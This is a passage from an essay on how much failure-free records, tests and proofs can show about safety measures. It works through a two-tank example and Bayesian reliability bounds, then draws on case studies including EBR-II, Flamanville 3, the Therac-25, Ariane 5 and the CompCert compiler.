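The second assumption is monotonicity, which means that a working alarm never causes an overflow. A false alarm could cause one if it led an operator to open the wrong valve. Without this assumption, the data usually give only a range. For example, if 1% of transfers overflowed with a working alarm and 2% without one, then between 1% and 2% of safe transfers needed the alarm. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows these ranges by using knowledge about the causes involved. An engineer could add such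 knowledge by ruling out the valve mistake from the plant's layout.

The same formula applies to the room. In the plant as built, a transfer without the room would overflow only if the pump stuck and the alarm failed. The probability of this is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so the room was needed in one safe transfer in 5,000. Unlike the alarm's 2%, this figure can come only from the model, because the plant has no records of transfers without the room.

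## What does a record without accidents show about a measure said never to fail?

The plant has records of thousands of transfers with the spare room in place, and none ended in an overflow. This is much weaker evidence that the spare room never fails than one might expect from the number of transfers, because in nearly all of them the receiver would have stayed dry without that room.

### Counting the occasions that matter

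With two stuck pumps a year, the alarm has been needed about 60 times in 30 years. It fails once in 100 times, so we would expect the plant to have needed the spare room in the receiver 0.6 times. There is about a 55% chance that the plant never needed it, so more likely than not, the record would be just as clean if the receiver had always been too small.

Only demands that reached a measure are evidence about it, and someone has to decide what counts as a demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, treat a demand on a reactor's protection system as a whole episode, from the departure from safe conditions to the shutdown, so a computer's checking the temperature ten times a second does not count as ten demands. A stuck pump and a failed alarm count as a demand on the spare room only if the liquid would have gone over the rim without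 it, so counting these demands also requires a judgment about what would have happened.

Even a long series of real demands cannot separate a perfect measure from a very reliable one. If a measure fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, then

P(n demands without a failure) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A perfect measure has a p of 0, so the result is 1. A measure that fails once in a million demands has a 99.9% chance of 1,000 successes in a row. Seeing 1,000 successes is therefore almost no evidence about which measure the plant has.

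### How much testing would it take?

An engineer may settle for showing that p is below some limit. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 failure-free demands as the number needed for 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many, so showing less than one failure in 10,000 takes about 46,000. At two demands a year, the plant's alarm would need about 2,300 years without a failure to support even the first claim.

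Tests can take the place of real demands only if they present each kind of demand as often as it arises in use, and if whoever judges the results recognises every failure.

Testing would take far too long to show that the most critical systems are as reliable as they need to be. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average, and one running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years. Fleet size helps explain why the requirement is so strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even one failure in a billion hours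 means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

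Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could do what would take a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that someone must check each answer. But many safeguards wait months or years between demands, and an engineer can simulate a high level in the receiver many times a day.

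In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is now whether the test equipment can be trusted to notice a failure, rather than how many tests can be run. They also deny that they ever set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what testing can show. Ashmore, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

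Even with such refinements, a record without failures can't support the most ambitious claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite a proposed British reactor whose protection system had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion demands without a failure.

### Believing that a measure is perfect

Another approach is to ask how likely it is that the measure will never fail. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls software perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment. The probability of perfection is the degree of belief that the software is perfect.

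Believing that a measure is perfect is appealing because an engineer who is 99% sure of it can be at least 99% confident of no failures in any number of demands. If the measure can fail, 99% confidence of no failures requires a failure probability per demand of about one in 10,000 for 100 demands, and about one in a million for 10,000 demands.

A claim that a measure never fails also rests on different evidence from a claim about how often it fails. A program that compares one sensor reading with a fixed limit and gives a yes-or-no answer may be simple enough for its designers to have got it completely right. Careful design, inspection and proof make that more likely, but they do not imply any particular failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard good engineering practice as evidence of perfection, and criticise standards that convert it directly into a number of failures per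 hour.

A record of successes can strengthen the belief. If b is the belief in perfection at the start, and the only alternative is a failure probability of p, then after n demands without a failure

new belief = b / [b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose an assessor is initially 90% confident that a measure never fails, and thinks that an imperfect measure would fail once in 1,000 demands. The probability that an imperfect measure would succeed 1,000 times in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 0.368. After 1,000 successes, the assessor's confidence therefore rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368), or about 96%. The table compares this with the result when the imperfect measure is assumed to fail less often.

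| Failure-free demands | If imperfect, fails once in 1,000 | If imperfect, fails once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 96.1% | 90.01% |
| 10,000 | 99.9995% | 90.09% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 96.1% |

The same 1,000 successes are moderately good evidence in the middle column and almost worthless in the last. The difference depends on how unreliable the measure would be if it were not perfect, which we cannot determine from the record itself.

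A constraint is easier to test when its absence would cause frequent failures. If the receiver were smaller than 8 cubic metres, it would overflow every time a full supply tank drained into it, so p would be 1. A single trial with a full supply tank and an empty receiver would rule out that mistake if nothing overflowed. The same trial gives almost no evidence about whether somebody will leave liquid in the receiver next month. To know what a test has shown, an engineer should therefore list the ways the constraint could be missing and consider each one separately.

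### Assuming the worst about what the assessor leaves out

The table assumes, unrealistically, that the measure is either perfect or fails at exactly one known rate. A real assessor would have to spread belief over every possible failure probability, and few people can do this in a way they would defend. With the conservative Bayesian method, the assessor needs to state only a few beliefs. The method then finds the distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result, and updates that one.

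Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, applied the method to perfection. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect and thinks there is a 5% chance that it fails more than once in 1,000 demands. That leaves 5% for everything in between. The worst distribution places this last 5% just above zero, at a failure probability so small that no record could reveal it. If θ is the belief in perfection and x is the belief that the failure probability is above y, the assessor can be sure only of

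belief in perfection after n successes ≥ θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ]

With these numbers, the guaranteed belief is 92.9% after 1,000 successes and 94.7% after 10,000. It can never exceed 0.90/0.95, which also rounds to 94.7%, because even an endless run of successes would rule out the bad program but not the nearly perfect one.

Zhao and co-authors thought this too pessimistic to be useful and looked for distributions that no reasonable assessor would hold. For example, it is odd to believe that an imperfect program has a 5% chance of failing at one exact rate. An example in Zhao's thesis limits the imperfect part of the belief to a family of smooth curves with a single peak. The guaranteed belief then rises to 95.7% after 1,000 successes and 99.3% after 10,000, and it approaches certainty as the record grows.

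The assessor has to rule out distributions before seeing the record, because doing so after a disappointing result would mean choosing beliefs to suit the conclusion. A regulator could also reasonably reject the family of curves, which Zhao offers only as an illustration, because the record is the same in both calculations and the increase from 94.7% to 99.3% comes entirely from an assumption about failure rates too small to observe.

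The worst distribution also depends on the question. Bishop and colleagues wanted a cautious figure for the chance of failure on the next demand. In one example, an expert is 99% sure that the true chance is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the cautious figure is 0.0105, because the remaining 1% of the expert's belief might all be in certain failure. After fifty successes, it falls to 0.00057. It never falls below 0.0005 unless the expert also gives some probability to the chance of failure being exactly zero.

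The worst case for the next demand puts the nearly good programs at exactly 0.0005, where they fail most often. With that distribution, confidence that the program is perfect would rise to certainty as successes accumulated, the opposite of what Zhao and co-authors found. Bishop and colleagues warn that a distribution cautious for one purpose may not be cautious for another. A safety case that states both the chance of failure on the next demand and the chance of perfection therefore needs two calculations.

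### Two safeguards, one of them possibly perfect

The idea of perfection is most useful when a second safeguard backs up the first. Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, has a computer-based protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one. Either can shut the reactor down. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the computer system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The regulators accepted one in 1,000, partly because the simpler system could be credited with higher reliability.

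Multiplying the two failure probabilities would again be valid only if the systems fail independently. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, each system fails on 10% of the hard demands, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each system then fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying gives one joint failure in a million, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Experiments with separately written programs have found this kind of overlap in failures, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) report in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

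Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by using the probability that the second system is not perfect instead of its failure probability. Let p be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a demand, and q the probability that the simple second system, B, is not perfect.

1. The pair fails only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. So the chance that the pair fails is no greater than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
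3. Whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. For given values of p and q, learning that B is imperfect therefore tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and we can multiply.

The result is

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p × q

The second step assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so hard demands that defeat both can't make the pair less reliable than calculated. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

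For the two tanks, A is the alarm and B is the spare room in the receiver. If the alarm fails once in 100 demands and the engineer is 99% sure that the room is perfect, an overflow follows at most one stuck pump in 10,000. But if staff leave too much liquid in the receiver before even one transfer in 1,000, the room is certainly not perfect, so q is 1 and the bound is no better than the alarm's own one in 100. The engineer can therefore use this result to credit a built-in feature, but not a condition that somebody has to restore every week.

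### What the multiplication leaves out

The third step assumes that p and q are known. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the designers misunderstood what the plant needs, which would count against B as well.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some shared mistake makes both systems useless. The bound becomes

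C + (1 − C) × p × q

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p and 1 in 100 for q, which gives a bound of about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If p and q were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over 1 in 100,000. Past a certain point, improving either system barely lowers the bound, and the claim depends mostly on C, which is a judgment about shared mistakes.

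Such mistakes do occur. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks still held plenty. The computer that moved the fuel could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one flawed idea of how to judge whether a control computer was healthy.

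A later method, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, does not need C. An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that q is too, can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. The method multiplies the two bounds and adds the 5% and 10% doubts. It needs no assumption about how the two beliefs are linked, but a 15% doubt about a nuclear safeguard is not very reassuring.

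Another objection concerns q, which Littlewood and Rushby interpret as the share of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced for the same task. Nobody can observe that population. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, and say they chose a very cautious value for that reason. A formal proof helps, but it only shows that the program meets a written specification, which may be wrong.

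### "Quasi-perfect" systems

Zhao and colleagues' pessimistic result arose because no record can distinguish a perfect system from one with a minute probability of failure. In their 2017 paper, they drop this distinction and call a system quasi-perfect if its failure probability is no more than a small number ε, chosen so that a failure during the system's life is unlikely. For a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years, or 100 in total, an ε of about 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure.

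If q is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

ε × (1 − q) + p × q

The first term covers a quasi-perfect B, which fails at most ε of the time even if A does not help. Setting ε to 0 gives the earlier result.

The change makes long records useful again. In one example, the assessor is fairly sure that at least 22% of programs from the process are perfect, and ε is one in a million. After 10 million demands without a failure, the bound for the pair at 85% confidence is about 1 in a million, compared with about 76 in a million when the calculation is based on strict perfection. After only 1,000 demands, the two bounds are almost equal. The advantage seems to appear when the number of successes exceeds 1/ε, so the assessor still needs the long testing that perfection was supposed to make unnecessary.

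Quasi-perfection also allows some credit for the spare room even if it is occasionally missing. If leftover liquid takes up the room in at most one demand in 500, ε is 0.002. With a 1% chance that the true rate is worse, and an alarm that fails once in 100 demands, the bound is 0.00198 + 0.0001, or about 1 in 480. That is better than the alarm's 1 in 100, but far worse than the 1 in 50,000 from multiplying 0.01 by 0.002. The bound is higher than that product because it doesn't assume that the alarm and the receiver check fail independently.

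A reviewer of the 2017 paper doubted that assessors who would not state a complete distribution would be happier to state a few points on it, since they would face the same legal consequences if wrong. Zhao and colleagues reply that stating a few points is still much simpler, and that an assessor who cannot do even that should not make the claim. This is a fair answer, but in giving it they concede that the mathematics cannot supply the assessor's beliefs.

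### A comparison with no second group

All these methods estimate how likely the measure is to fail. A manager deciding whether to keep the spare room also needs to know how much difference it makes, and a record of successes helps even less with that.

Statisticians usually estimate the effect of a measure by comparing cases that had it with similar cases that did not. They need some of each in every kind of situation that the estimate covers. If M is 1 when the measure is present, and L describes the situation, then

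0 < P(M = 1 | L) < 1

The plant as built violates the positivity condition because M is always 1. No transfers happen without the room, so the average number of overflows without it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. More data can supply a comparison that a small data set lacks by chance, but even a million more transfers would not supply this one, because the plant's design rules it out.

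A few cases of each kind may not be enough either. Suppose staff left 3 cubic metres in the receiver before 20 transfers, but all 20 were small jobs, with only 4 cubic metres in the supply tank. The records then allow a comparison for small jobs but not for full ones. A statistics program may still print an estimate for full jobs, but it will have extrapolated from the small ones.

The missing comparison has to come from somewhere else, such as other plants. Overflows at similar plants without spare room could show how often this plant would overflow without it, provided the plants are alike in everything else that matters. They may well not be, since a plant without spare room has a good reason to buy a better alarm. If its pump also sticks twice a year but its alarm fails only once in 1,000 demands, it has 0.002 overflows a year. The alarm here fails once in 100 demands, so removing the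 spare room would lead to 0.02 overflows a year. The comparison would therefore understate the value of the room tenfold.

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the failure-free operation of earlier products from the same development process as evidence that a new product is perfect. This assumes that the new product is similar enough to the earlier ones. Such evidence helps show whether a measure will fail, but not what would happen without the measure.

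Comparing a plant with its own earlier design avoids some differences between sites. The engineer compares the years before and after the larger receiver was installed, assuming that nothing else changed. But new equipment often arrives with new pumps, new procedures and retrained staff. If the plant bought the receiver because of an overflow, the earlier years will also look worse than they typically were. The comparison may also be too short. At 0.02 overflows a year, the plant had an 82% chance of going ten years without an overflow even with the smaller receiver, and the records before and after would then look the same.

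Removing the measure on purpose gives the most direct evidence. The engineer could put 3 cubic metres of water in the receiver, fill the supply tank with 8 more, disconnect the alarm, run the pump until the supply tank is empty and watch 1 cubic metre spill. This assumes that water behaves enough like the flammable liquid, which might froth. The trial would show what happens when the pump sticks, the alarm fails and the receiver lacks room for the supply, but not how often the pump and alarm fail together.

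A model can supply that frequency by combining parts that satisfy the positivity condition. The pump sticks in only some transfers and the alarm fails only some tests, so the plant can estimate both rates from its own records. The equation O = P × F × N then gives the number of overflows without the room, a situation nobody has observed. For two tanks and a pipe, the equation is so simple that the model is better evidence than any comparison with another plant. For a large plant with thousands of interacting parts, the equations may be the least certain part of the model.

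Even the simple model assumes that people would behave the same way if the room were missing. Operators who knew that a stuck pump could flood the floor might stand by during every transfer, ready to switch the pump off by hand. The model would then overstate the room's benefit.

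## How have claims that a failure was impossible held up?

A plant's own records cannot show what would happen without a constraint, but other evidence sometimes can. Engineers may switch a safeguard off on purpose, a new model of a machine may leave one out, or somebody may test a program proved correct alongside unproved ones. Such comparisons exist for two reactors, a radiotherapy machine, a rocket and two kinds of proved software. In each case, somebody had ruled out a failure or come close to doing so.

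### A reactor that shut itself down

The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small power reactor in Idaho, with metal fuel cooled by liquid sodium, that Argonne National Laboratory ran from 1964. Argonne's engineers held that if the cooling failed, the rising temperature would itself stop the chain reaction before the fuel was damaged. *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests* (Planchon, Singer and colleagues, 1985) attributes about a quarter of this effect at power to the fuel, half to the expansion of sodium and steel, and a quarter to the expansion of the control rods. The usual explanation, as in Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Fades*, covers only the fuel's share. It says that hot metal expands, so the atoms in the fuel move apart and sustain the reaction less well.

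Argonne tested the claim twice on 3 April 1986. When the first test began, the reactor was running at its full power of 60 megawatts and sodium was entering the core at about 344 °C (Sumner and Wei, 2012, *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*). The operators cut the power to the main pumps, as a complete blackout would, and the pumps took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop. Chang, Mohr and colleagues (1987), in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, report that the core temperature rose substantially, peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell much lower as the chain reaction died away. No control rods dropped in to stop it, and no operator intervened.

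In the second test the operators stopped the flow of sodium that carried heat from the reactor to the steam generators. The sodium returning to the core became hotter, and the power fell. The temperature at the core outlet never rose above its starting value. The reactor ended up only 45 °C hotter than the initial temperature at the core inlet.

Simple arithmetic could have predicted that figure. Reactivity measures how strongly a chain reaction tends to grow, and physicists express it in a unit called the dollar. Going from full power to none gives back 0.30 dollars of reactivity at EBR-II, and each degree of warming at the inlet takes away about 0.007. The reaction should therefore stop when the inlet has warmed by

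0.30 / 0.007 ≈ 43 °C

Both numbers can come from small, harmless changes to a running reactor, like those in Wade's method. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) concludes that such changes predicted very reliably how the reactor would behave in the full tests. These results answer much of the critics' objection that nobody could prove inherent safety by test without risking serious damage to a reactor.

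### What the operators left switched on

The first test had more safeguards than short accounts of it suggest. Idaho National Laboratory's *1986 Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* describes operators taking the shutdown systems out of service. Planchon and colleagues, who ran the tests, report that they bypassed the automatic shutdowns that respond to low flow and to high temperature at the fuel assembly outlets, and replaced them with one that would act if an instrumented fuel assembly became too hot. A separate computer circuit would have dropped a control rod if the pumps had slowed too quickly. The team also disconnected the control rod motors so that no fault could pull a rod out during the test. They did not need to bypass any of the normal shutdowns for the second test, because the power fell before any of them would have acted.

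These precautions show which conditions the claim depended on, such as the pumps slowing down gradually. The next table gives the highest temperature, allowing for uncertainty, that the team predicted for the cladding (the metal tube around the fuel) in three tests planned from full power.

| Time for the main pumps to stop | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 604 °C |
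| 300 seconds | 672 °C |
| 95 seconds | 802 °C |

The normal limit for a fault that operators should expect during a reactor's life was 715 °C. To run the 95-second test, the team first had to justify a higher limit, which they did by heating fuel in furnaces and running one assembly hot inside the reactor until the assembly failed. They had also rebuilt the pump drives with new controls that kept each pump connected to its heavy motor-generator set, whose stored energy kept the sodium moving for longer after a complete loss of power. In 1985, such a loss typically stopped the pumps in about a minute. The team's own analysis showed that the reactor still needed an automatic shutdown to stay within its limits after an abrupt loss of flow at high power.

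Another condition was that nobody withdrew a control rod. The analysis showed that a rod moving out during the test could easily overpower the natural feedback and overheat the fuel. The feedback can also raise the power, if the sodium entering the reactor gets colder. Of the controller failures that Chang and colleagues examined, the worst sent too much sodium round the secondary loop, which cools the reactor's inlet. Uranium oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter than metal fuel, and Planchon and colleagues expected an oxide core to respond much less favourably to the same accidents.

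The test can be compared with one in June 1984, in which operators stopped the pumps in much the same way but inserted the control rods at the same moment. The reactor came through both tests safely, so the rods were not needed for this accident. Nobody ran the reactor without both the rods and the feedback, so what the feedback prevented is still known only from calculation. That calculation is well supported, because the team compared measured and predicted temperatures after each of 19 loss-of-flow tests, beginning at 17% of full power, before going on to the next.

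Sackett (1997), in *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype*, writes that EBR-II needed no emergency electrical power to protect its core, and that none of its pumps or valves had to meet the standards for safety equipment. The claim about power seems well founded for the accidents in the tests, but the claim about pumps and valves deserves more caution. If the fuel stays cool enough only because a pump takes 95 seconds to stop, safety depends on the pump's inertia, and someone has to make sure that the next pump has it too.

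### Steel and welds at Flamanville

In 1985 the Argonne team observed that the reliability of passive features depends heavily on how well they are designed and manufactured. The Flamanville 3 reactor, on the coast of Normandy, became an expensive test of this. Its owner, Électricité de France (EDF), relied on high standards of manufacture to treat two kinds of failure as excluded: the bursting of the reactor pressure vessel, and a break in the main steam lines, which carry steam from the steam generators towards the turbine.

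In late 2014 the manufacturer, Areva, found too much carbon in steel of the kind used for the vessel's domed top and bottom. The French regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), made the problem public in April 2015. The carbon content reached about 0.30% in places, above the target of 0.22%. Extra carbon makes steel less tough, so a crack can spread through it more easily.

The earlier example of a pressure vessel, which a crack 40 millimetres deep could break, shows why this matters. In simple fracture mechanics, the depth at which a crack becomes dangerous under a given stress varies with the square of the toughness. If the steel is 20% less tough than expected, the dangerous depth falls to

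40 × 0.8² = 25.6 millimetres

With the same 10 millimetres allowed for growth, a new vessel must have no crack deeper than 15.6 millimetres, which is barely more than the 15 millimetres that inspectors can reliably find. Nobody would have noticed this from the drawings or the vessel's behaviour.

No one could cut up the vessel already installed in the reactor, so Areva cut up several similar domes it had forged for other projects and tested the pieces. In October 2017 ASN concluded that the steel was still tough enough for the loads it would face, including those in accidents. But the original argument had rested on the quality of manufacture, and to make up for what had been lost, ASN required EDF to inspect the bottom of the vessel for cracks throughout the vessel's life. EDF could not show that the same inspections were feasible on the vessel's head, so ASN allowed it to use that head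 only until the end of 2024. When the reactor's start was delayed, ASN moved the deadline to the first major shutdown.

The steam lines fared worse. EDF had promised a higher standard of welding than the ordinary rules require, but not all the firms doing the work had been told of it, and inspections at the time missed defects that later ones found. Eight of the welds were inside the passages through the containment walls, where they were very hard to reach. EDF proposed to start the reactor and repair them afterwards, but ASN refused in June 2019. The welding had departed from the required standard in so many ways that ASN no longer accepted that a break in these welds was extremely unlikely, so EDF could no longer exclude one. That autumn EDF raised its estimate of the plant's cost by €1.5 billion. It repaired the welds with purpose-built remote-controlled equipment.

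In May 2024, ASN authorised the reactor to start. It first supplied electricity to the grid that December and reached full power a year later. EDF scheduled the vessel head replacement for a long shutdown beginning in autumn 2026.

No vessel burst and no steam line broke, but the evidence for excluding those failures did not hold up. Other assessors could adopt ASN's reason for treating the two cases differently. New tests could show directly that the vessel's steel was good enough, but the exclusion for the welds had consisted of a promise about quality, and little supported it once that promise was broken. The case also shows a drawback of exclusion that a risk calculation leaves out. A plant designed to survive a broken steam line could have tolerated a doubtful weld, at least for a while.

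### One software fault in two machines

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. It could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. The target was always supposed to be between the strong beam and the patient. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and several died.

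*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents, including one at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. An operator there typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, part of the software did not register it. The machine then moved the target out of the way, as electron treatment requires, but kept the beam at the strength for X-rays. A patient who should have received 180 rads received roughly 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second.

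AECL's engineers told the hospital that the machine could not have overdosed anyone. The hospital put it back into use, and within days a second patient received a fatal dose in the same way. AECL had given similar assurances after earlier accidents elsewhere.

AECL's confidence went back to a 1983 safety analysis, which explicitly left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but gave no justification for that figure. In machine builders' terms, AECL had excluded a fault, but it had done so for a program, which can fail in far more ways than a relay or a metal tongue.

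An older machine, the Therac-20, shared some of the Therac-25's software. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the university's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then hardly at all for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, he tried the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries and found that certain sequences blew the fuses. Both programs had the same fault, but the Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that checked the machine's set-up and kept the beam off if it was wrong. AECL had left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the checks.

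This comparison is close to the experiment that a plant cannot run on its own tanks. The same error arose in both machines, but it blew a fuse in the one with interlocks and killed a patient in the one without them. The machines differed in other ways too, but the physical reason for the different outcomes is clear enough that this hardly matters.

The interlocks were active measures that left a trace every time they acted. Unlike the spare room in the receiver, they therefore had a record of how often they were needed, but nobody read it that way. The Therac-20's software had been making dangerous errors all along, and the interlocks had been catching them. The staff in Chicago saw the blown fuses as a nuisance and the years without harm as evidence that the software was sound. A clean record with two safeguards in place doesn't show how well one of them would work alone. An engineer who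 wants to remove a safeguard should first find out how often it has acted.

A second fault in the Therac-25 involved arithmetic. While the operator was setting up, the program added 1 to a variable on every pass through a routine, and it checked the position of the machine's parts only if the variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte, which can hold only the values 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that instant, the beam could come on with the parts in the wrong place. A patient in Yakima, Washington, died after an accident of this kind in January 1987. The programmer presumably assumed that repeatedly adding 1 would never produce zero, as is true of ordinary numbers.

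### A number that was supposed to stay small

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The board of inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's motion. The unit stopped when it tried to convert a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, because the value exceeded 32,767, the largest number that format can hold.

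The software came from Ariane 4. Its engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause an error of this kind. Protecting each one takes computing time, and they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they protected only four. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and they credited those constraints with preventing an error.

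The reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, and the software flew without this failure. Ariane 5 followed a different path, on which horizontal velocity built up about five times as fast. The program was unchanged, so the resulting number was too large for the space allotted to it.

The rocket carried two identical units, and the backup had stopped for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. Duplication protects against a part breaking, but neither unit had broken. The main computer then treated an error message from the stopped unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart.

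The board found no justification in the program itself for leaving the conversions unprotected. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so no test compared the expected values with the limit. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by feeding the flight data into a simulation, and the same test would have revealed it before the launch.

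The calculation that failed also served no purpose at that point. It helped to align the unit before lift-off, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while into the flight so that a countdown interrupted at the last moment could restart quickly, which Ariane 5 did not need. A calculation cannot overflow if the program does not perform it, so Kletz's advice about chemicals would have applied here too.

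Failures of this type also appear to be common in aviation software. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, holds that all aircraft incidents caused by software stemmed from flawed requirements rather than faulty programming, though this might not be true in other fields. The Therac-25 is a counterexample from medicine.

### A compiler with proved and unproved parts

Testing can never cover every input to a program, but a correct mathematical proof can rule out a certain kind of error for all of them. This makes proved software the closest thing in engineering to the arithmetic of the two tanks.

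A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. Its worst failure is to produce wrong instructions without warning, because the programmer will not find the mistake by searching the original program. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France developed CompCert, a compiler for the language C, and wrote a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program.

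In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested compilers using a tool that generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs that the developers had not known about, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two compilers that much of the world's software depends on. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

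Yang and colleagues found that the CompCert compiler also produced wrong code, but the errors came from outside the proof. Some were in the first stage of translation, which was unproved at the time, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of it. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong-code errors in the stages that the proof covered and found none. They found such errors in the corresponding stages of every other compiler they tested.

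The comparison with GCC and LLVM is suggestive but not quite fair, because those compilers do much more to make programs run fast and so have more places to go wrong. The comparison between CompCert's proved and unproved parts is more convincing, because the same people wrote both and the same random programs went through both, but errors appeared only in the unproved part. A little doubt remains because the two parts do different jobs.

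Another problem in CompCert resembles Ariane's. For some programs it produced an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The proof had not excluded this, because its description of the processor put no limit on the size of the number. CompCert's developers had assumed, without proving it, that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject a number that was too large. It did, so in this case the user got an error message instead of a wrong result.

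### Bugs at the edges of proved systems

A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers, which must stay in agreement even when messages are lost and machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy examined three such systems that researchers had proved correct: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers.

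Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the layer of ordinary code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. For example, a server that crashed while replacing its saved data could lose that data. Three were in the specifications, so the proof was correct but established the wrong thing. The other two were in the tools that check proofs, and could make a tool accept a program it should have rejected. None was in the rules the computers use to reach agreement, where unproved systems often have faults.

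The proofs therefore worked where they applied. This may be little comfort to users, who lose their data all the same when the server's connection to the disk is faulty. But Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the assumptions around the proofs, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The bugs were in a small part of what the proofs relied on, mostly where proved code met unproved code, so testing that boundary took much less work than testing everything.

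### How a correct proof can fail to give safety

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, had set out in advance how a program with a proof can still cause harm:

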